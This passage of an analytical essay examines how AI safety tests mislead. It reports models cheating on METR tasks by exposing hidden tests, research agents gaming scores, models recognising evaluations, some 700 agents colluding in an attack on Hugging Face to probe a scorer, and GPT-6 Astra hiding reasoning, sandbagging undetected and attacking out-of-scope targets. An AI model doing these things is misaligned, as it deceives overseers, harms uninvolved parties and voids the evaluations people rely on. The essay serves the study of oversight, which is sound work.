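The models in these experiments drifted towards flaws in the proxy but showed no sign of looking for them. Newer models can find and exploit flaws in a test. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. It measures capability, but developers and evaluators use such results to judge how dangerous a model might be.

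Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
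| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two legitimately, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 40% if they discard those attempts and 70% if they count cheating as success. The model is above the 50% line only under the last rule.

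None of the rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

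METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the independent measurement had failed, outsiders depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

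OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

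### Researchers who search for a high score

A researcher who tries many methods and keeps the best can also produce a misleading score, even if the model doesn't cheat. AI agents make this much faster. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that had to arrange items into a hierarchy of groups and was scored on how coherent the groups were. It found that it could raise the score by making more groups, because a group of one item is perfectly coherent, but the resulting hierarchy was useless. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their usability targets at once.

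In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up a similar search for ways to make models safer, with many more precautions. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small open model in runs of about 30 minutes. The agents saw each method's scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

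The score measured how far a method moved the original model toward a perfect result, as a share of the total distance, similar to the performance gap recovered. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a goal. These figures are probably too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

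Chen and colleagues therefore checked the methods on tests that the search had not used. On a benchmark that they kept from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they needed another untouched test. For this they used Petri, an automated audit that puts the model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also helped on models up to 4.7 times as large.

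These are good checks, and they show that the agents did more than find ways to pass particular tests. But a model can do better than an untrained one and still deceive people fairly often. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

When Chen and colleagues required the agents to find more original methods, benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In the Petri audit, though, the new method for flattery did worse than the old one, while the new method for power-seeking did much better. The extra tests were necessary because someone who saw only the benchmarks would have missed this difference.

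In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This comparison is less convincing because Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to guide its search, whereas the Petri audit was an independent test in the main experiment.

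Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. However, the reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might manipulate the tests.

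### Safety scores that rise with capability

Chen and colleagues compared each trained model with its own earlier version, so they could credit the improvement to the training method. But published safety results often compare different models, and a newer model may score better just because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. The title means presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

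They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer behaviour, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

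| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
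| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model. More capable models scored worse on tests of flattery and dangerous knowledge, so greater capability did not make them safer overall.

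Small choices in a measure can decide the outcome. One common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between its stated probability and what happened. If a model always claims confidence c in its answers and is right with probability p, its Brier score for being right is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

and lower is better. A model that claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, although its confidence is exactly justified. A model that claims 90% and is right 95% of the time scores 0.05, mostly because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier-score results and accuracy across language models. When they measured only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

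Benchmark creators cannot always prevent misuse of their work. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that its creators meant only as a comparison for the ones that test bias. Scores on the comparison questions correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used them as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues also think researchers are tempted to call capability work "safety" when they apply for grants.

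A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. TruthfulQA, for example, may measure a real benefit that more capable models provide. Ren and colleagues would answer that this benefit will probably arrive anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. They also accept that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero. Their figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, and they recommend checking the correlations regularly because training methods change.

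Ren and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their criticism of research on scalable oversight, which tries to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor. They found that scores on two question sets used in this research, QuALITY and GPQA, mostly track capability, and concluded that many of the methods were repackaged capability research. But a debate experiment usually compares the same judge with and without a debate, so differences between models cannot explain the result. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often agreed to hold the model fixed and later stopped doing so. That is a good reason to check whether a particular study held the model fixed, but not to dismiss the studies that did.

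Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning. Their evidence is that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. For instance, people made similar arguments for several tests of resistance to attack, but scores on some tracked capability closely and scores on others did not. This is a good reason not to settle questions about trained models by argument alone. It hardly applies to theorems like logical induction, which don't involve predictions about benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues accept that speculation can help identify dangers, and their own view that safety research should be separable from capability research is also partly conceptual.

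### Problems chosen because they are measurable

Chen and colleagues say they studied failures that already have benchmarks, and they contrast these with tasks that are harder to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report. Starting with benchmarked failures was sensible for a first test of automated research. The researchers also note that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, which leaves an automated researcher with no score to improve.

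Choosing problems because their results are easy to measure does more damage if most of a field does it. An area with quick, clear results looks productive, so it attracts money and new researchers, who produce more results. Suppose 19 out of 20 researchers worked on measurable problems while the most important problems lay elsewhere. Most job openings and ideas for follow-up studies would still be in the measurable areas, so a funder who responded to demand would make the imbalance worse.

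The evidence that this has happened is indirect. These studies show that individual teams choose problems partly for their clear scores, but not how the whole field divides its effort. There is also no agreed list of important problems to compare that division with. MIRI avoided this bias by looking for problems that few people were studying, but such problems aren't necessarily important.

### Proxies in theoretical work

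Theoretical work can also be judged by proxies. A researcher can choose a definition because it leads to a proof, and one of Open Philanthropy's advisors had a related worry about the definition in *Inductive Coherence*. If funders reward theorems, researchers have a reason to prefer definitions that are easy to satisfy. Ren and colleagues also describe a habit of counting work as safety research because a safety team or a famous researcher produced it. This could happen with a theorem as easily as with a benchmark.

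Two things limit the problem. A published theorem includes its definition, so a critic can see exactly what the researcher chose. Goodhart effects also depend on how hard people optimise, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out. MIRI's ten or so papers in fifteen months gave far fewer chances for a result to look good by luck than the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried in runs of a few days. But with so few papers, theorists also get much less feedback, and those who follow a bad proxy may take years to notice.

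### Held-out tests, several measures and replication

The most direct defence is a test that nobody has used to choose or improve the method. The test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because anyone who selects methods by their results on it is partly selecting for luck. Keeping it secret helps, but then outsiders cannot inspect it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that publishing a measure makes it easier to game, while hiding it leaves people with a very incomplete understanding of the system. MIRI's donors faced a similar difficulty. A trusted outsider could help in both cases, here by holding the test.

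Using several measures makes it harder to score well by exploiting one. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the share of each gap that a method closed, which multiplies the results instead of adding them. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps would average 53% ordinarily but have a geometric mean of zero. In a test on a single benchmark, their agents' improvements did not carry over to other benchmarks. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends combining several measures with human judgements, because search engines tuned to one measure can do worse with real users.

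The formula for regressional Goodhart shows how much averaging several measures can help. If noise has three times the variance of true value, a score of 2 implies an expected true value of 0.5. Averaging three measures with independent errors cuts the noise variance to a third, so an average of 2 implies an expected true value of 1. But if all three measures have the same errors, the expected value stays at 0.5. Benchmarks that rely on the same AI judge, or on the same idea of what deception looks like, may share most of their errors. Manheim accepts in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that some distortion is unavoidable with any measure.

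Replication corrects well for luck. If quality and noise have equal variances, a method that first scored 2 will score 1 on average when another team measures it again. Replication on new models can also show whether a method depended on the details of one setup, as it did when Wen and colleagues tried one of their top methods on Claude Sonnet 4. But replication doesn't correct flaws in the test itself. If ten laboratories ran METR's tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and all counted its exploits as successes, they might agree closely on an incorrect time horizon of hundreds of hours.

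## Whether test results carry over to real use and to stronger models

Even a test that nobody has gamed shows only how one model behaves under one set of conditions. Developers also want to know how the model will behave in real use, and whether the methods that made it safe will still work on a more capable successor. The case for prosaic alignment depends heavily on quick feedback, which is much less useful if later models fail in ways that today's do not.

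### Why early feedback might mislead

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and try again. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this works for AI, people will probably fix the dangerous problems in time. He thinks a catastrophe would therefore most likely come from problems that trial and error cannot fix, and that researchers should concentrate on those.

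Wentworth's argument can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose trial and error has an 80% chance of working, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it works and 50% if it fails. The total risk is then 0.8% + 10% = 10.8%, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the cases where trial and error fails. But knowing where the risk lies doesn't show researchers which work would reduce it. If they get no feedback in those cases, they and their donors may struggle to tell useful work from useless work. The argument therefore favours funding the research that outsiders can judge least well.

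Wentworth describes several ways for the process to fail. In one example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks training a model on people's ratings has the same effect. It fixes some problems, but the ones that remain are those raters tend to overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceptive.

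People may also not know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage it did to people took decades of widespread use to appear, and no laboratory test would have revealed it. Some goals are hard to measure at all. In an example Wentworth takes from Christiano, a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should.

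In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts more specifically that some AI system will become very capable in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, without its good behaviour carrying over to them. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that many different tasks reward accurate beliefs and good planning, so training on almost any of them pushes a system towards the same general skills. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its developers' goals, because a good planner can pursue almost any goal.

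Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in video games to follow instructions, let operators remove it from a game and avoid needless destruction. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities extend to new fields, where it has good reasons to avoid being switched off, and it stops behaving as it was trained to.

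On this view, alignment scores will keep improving until they no longer matter. Soares said in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He also admitted that most of the early evidence he expected had already appeared, so people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might models that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, but he could not specify the levels. This leaves outsiders with little to check. Soares and his opponents both expect good scores, so such scores can't count for or against his prediction.

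### Why early failures might teach enough

Christiano agrees with much of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he accepts that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He also thinks people will have to rely on careful reasoning more than usual for some of the largest questions.

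Yudkowsky argued that people must succeed on the first attempt that really matters. Christiano accepts that, but he thinks researchers can learn from earlier attempts. They can build small examples of alignment failures and try to fix them. They can also set standards for understanding a model's internals and see whether they meet them. He thinks they can even study, in advance, the possibility that a model will behave well only to deceive its developers. Later in 2022 he put the chance that researchers could study this in weaker models at over 50%, if it turns out to be a real problem.

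Christiano also doubts that training will involve a single large jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a model as its abilities grow. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders can choose the traits they want. He suspects that people bred carefully for friendliness would stay friendly across the present range of human ability, though the method might break down far beyond it.

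A participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) explains the gradual view by saying that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to manage the step from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the next one. This is reasonable as long as developers can tell at each step whether they have succeeded. If their tests become less reliable as models improve, small steps offer much less protection.

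In 2017, Dewey expected that if a lack of basic theory exposed people to many unforeseen failures, some informative ones would happen before systems became extremely powerful. But he was fairly sure that certain failures would not appear early, because they require a system with broad and powerful abilities. His disagreement with MIRI was therefore partly about what share of failures would appear early, and one early failure cannot settle that.

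*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* compares Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. This helps explain why both claims can seem plausible. A model that answers questions under constant review gets corrected often, while one that works alone for weeks has many chances to encounter situations nobody prepared it for.

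| Subject | Wentworth and Soares | Christiano and Dewey |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in early systems | Developers see some, but may remove the signs and leave the cause | Some are informative enough to show what later systems need |
| Better alignment scores | Likely, and possibly misleading | Useful if researchers keep testing as abilities grow |
| Deceptive behaviour | May leave testers with nothing to see | Researchers can probably study it in weaker models |
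| Much more capable systems | Soares expects skills to carry over and good behaviour to fail | Christiano expects gradual growth, with time to adjust the training |

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

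Developers have since reported more evaluation awareness in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic described "concerning hints" in Claude Opus 4.8 that seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Using other measurements, it also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put such thoughts into words. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. These teams used different tests and definitions, so their figures don't form a single trend.

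The figures for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, show how much the method matters. Anthropic compared what the model wrote with signs of awareness in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, gives this breakdown of the model's turns in test conversations:

| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
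| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written remarks only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of turns, but the model mentioned testing in fewer than one in twenty of those (0.3% of all turns). Someone who read only the text would have missed nearly all of them. The internal method also had gaps. The model mentioned testing in 1.1% of turns, and most of those (0.8% of all turns) showed no clear internal sign. At least one of the two measures must be unreliable, and perhaps both are.

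A simple calculation shows when this should worry people. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of test runs, recognises a share a of them as tests, and never misbehaves when it does. Its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining runs is

r / (1 − a).

If testers see misbehaviour in 1% of runs, and the model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise the test, the correction depends on how many tests it recognises. If it recognises 41.1% of them, the rate in the remaining runs is about 1.7%, which is a modest correction. But if it silently recognised 95%, the rate would be 20%. Recognition that nobody can detect is therefore more alarming than the reported figures. The calculation also assumes that the tests a model fails to recognise resemble ordinary use.

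Researchers can check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test by suppressing the internal signs of that recognition. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, in results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from a developer, while most other results changed little. Its ordinary test scores may therefore somewhat overstate how well it behaves. But the suppression may also have made the model worse at recognising real misuse, if noticing that a request looks like a test is part of how it notices that a request is suspicious. The method also did little to reduce the model's unstated awareness of being tested.

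*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It also objects that models from the same family do much of the evaluating, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. As the critique says, none of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but it is a reason to be less confident in the model's favourable results.

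The growth of evaluation awareness so far supports Wentworth's argument, because it can make ordinary tests less informative as models improve. But the evidence also supports Christiano's claim that early work on the problem is possible, since researchers found evaluation awareness in models they could still study, measured it and ran an experiment on its effects.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI gave AI agents a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but around 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised large joint efforts to cheat. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

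The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They also worried about a check on their methods that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

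The investigators say "seemed" because they inferred these motives from messages and written reasoning. If they are right, the incident is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, because the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer rather than do the task well or harm Hugging Face for its own sake. The damage spread to a company that had nothing to do with the test.

Both sides had reason to expect models to exploit how people scored them. The attack favours Dewey's more specific expectation, because it was a serious failure that people could see and study before AI had become too powerful to stop. But the agents also reached some milestones together that they could not have reached alone, which tests of individual agents could easily have missed. That supports Wentworth's warning about not knowing what to look for.

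Developers still may not learn the right lesson. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If it is the last, Dewey could be right that informative failures come first, but people could still have too few of them.

### GPT-6 Astra's better scores and less readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later and said it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

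This is a large improvement, but a score of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a model passes all n independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, it could still fail about once in a hundred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

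*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs of this test, so it may have behaved well because it suspected a trap. Astra also stayed within its target in the other half, and suspicion can explain those runs only if the model kept it out of its written reasoning. The critique calls this plausible because Astra can do much more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could.

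The gains were also smaller in more realistic settings. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. The critic reads OpenAI's results as showing that misbehaviour fell by a factor of two or three in realistic work environments, and takes this pattern as a sign that OpenAI trained away the particular failure it had just suffered but left the underlying tendency in place. However, a broad improvement that was largest where OpenAI worked hardest would produce a similar pattern.

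Meanwhile, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. Monitors look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that the score on one measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

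Monitors may have flagged Astra less often because they missed more of its serious misbehaviour. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved seriously 100 times, and monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would fall by half although the behaviour was the same. However, the critic reports that minor flags were about as common for Astra as for Sol, which counts against this explanation, because monitors that had simply become half as sensitive should have raised fewer of those too. The explanation could still hold if Astra hid only its worst behaviour, but OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which people asked the model to evade monitoring.

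Both sides expected better test scores, but falling monitorability fits Soares's and Wentworth's views better than Christiano's. None of them predicted this particular measurement, but it shows overseers having less evidence about a more capable model. A commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argued that Anthropic's own reports justified less confidence with each generation of its models, because the company's methods rely on models being unable to hide their misbehaviour.

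An outside test gave a less favourable comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave agents simulated hacking tasks. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

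Astra ranked far above Sol for staying within its limits on OpenAI's test, but far below Sol on this one. Part of the reason may be that completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded a fifth of the time, the results would look much like these. Even then, a model with the same bad tendency and more skill does more harm. Either way, Astra's perfect score on one test of restraint did not carry over to another.

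### The model that OpenAI shelved

Tests can still be useful if they stop a bad model. After the incident, OpenAI introduced an initial period of restricted use for new models of this class, and alignment tests they must pass before staff can use them widely. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company then dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

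This is good evidence for Christiano's side. OpenAI's tests distinguished a model it considered unacceptable from one it had been willing to release, and the result changed an expensive decision. If more capable models learned to pass every test, this one should have passed. Soares could reply that his prediction is about systems more capable than any of these, and that models that openly fail tests are not the ones he fears most.

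In this case, good behaviour also did not carry over reliably from one model to the next. OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra specifically for staying within scope, and the name GPT-6.1 suggests a modest update. On the gradual view, developers manage each small step as it comes. The case fits that view only because the test worked and the developer noticed the problem.

One rejected model shows that the tests can catch a bad model, but not how often they miss one. Estimating that would require models with known faults, as in AuditBench, or later discoveries of faults in models that had passed. Neither would be nearly enough to test Soares's main prediction, because no model has yet made the leap in ability he described.

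### Evidence that stays inside the companies

OpenAI's staff saw the scores and transcripts behind their decision on GPT-6.1, while everyone else had only a press report. A developer normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so outsiders mostly see detailed results for models that passed. They can't tell from those results alone how well the tests separate good models from bad ones.

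The Hugging Face investigation gave outsiders far more than this, but OpenAI limited what they could examine and publish. The company set the dates that the investigators could cover and left out earlier incidents during training. It could remove any non-public information from their report except the scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues included over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, citing its intellectual property. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise.

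They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future. They said this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

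A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the access that American transport-safety investigators get after a crash, required by law if companies refused. OpenAI let outsiders see over a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than MIRI's donors ever saw of its private research. But unlike those donors, who knew they were seeing almost nothing, readers of a system card can easily mistake a company's selection for the whole record.

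Companies sometimes publish results that hurt them. OpenAI had little commercial reason to say that its new flagship was harder to monitor, so that admission deserves more trust than its claim that Astra was better aligned. But outsiders can rarely repeat either measurement, because the models, tests and training data belong to the company. Feedback that a developer gets within hours may reach outsiders months later, in part, or not at all.

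The largest gap in outsiders' knowledge is what caused the agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address its source. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without one, outsiders can see that Astra passed a test modelled on the attack, but they can't tell whether OpenAI removed the cause or only stopped the behaviour that the test checks for.
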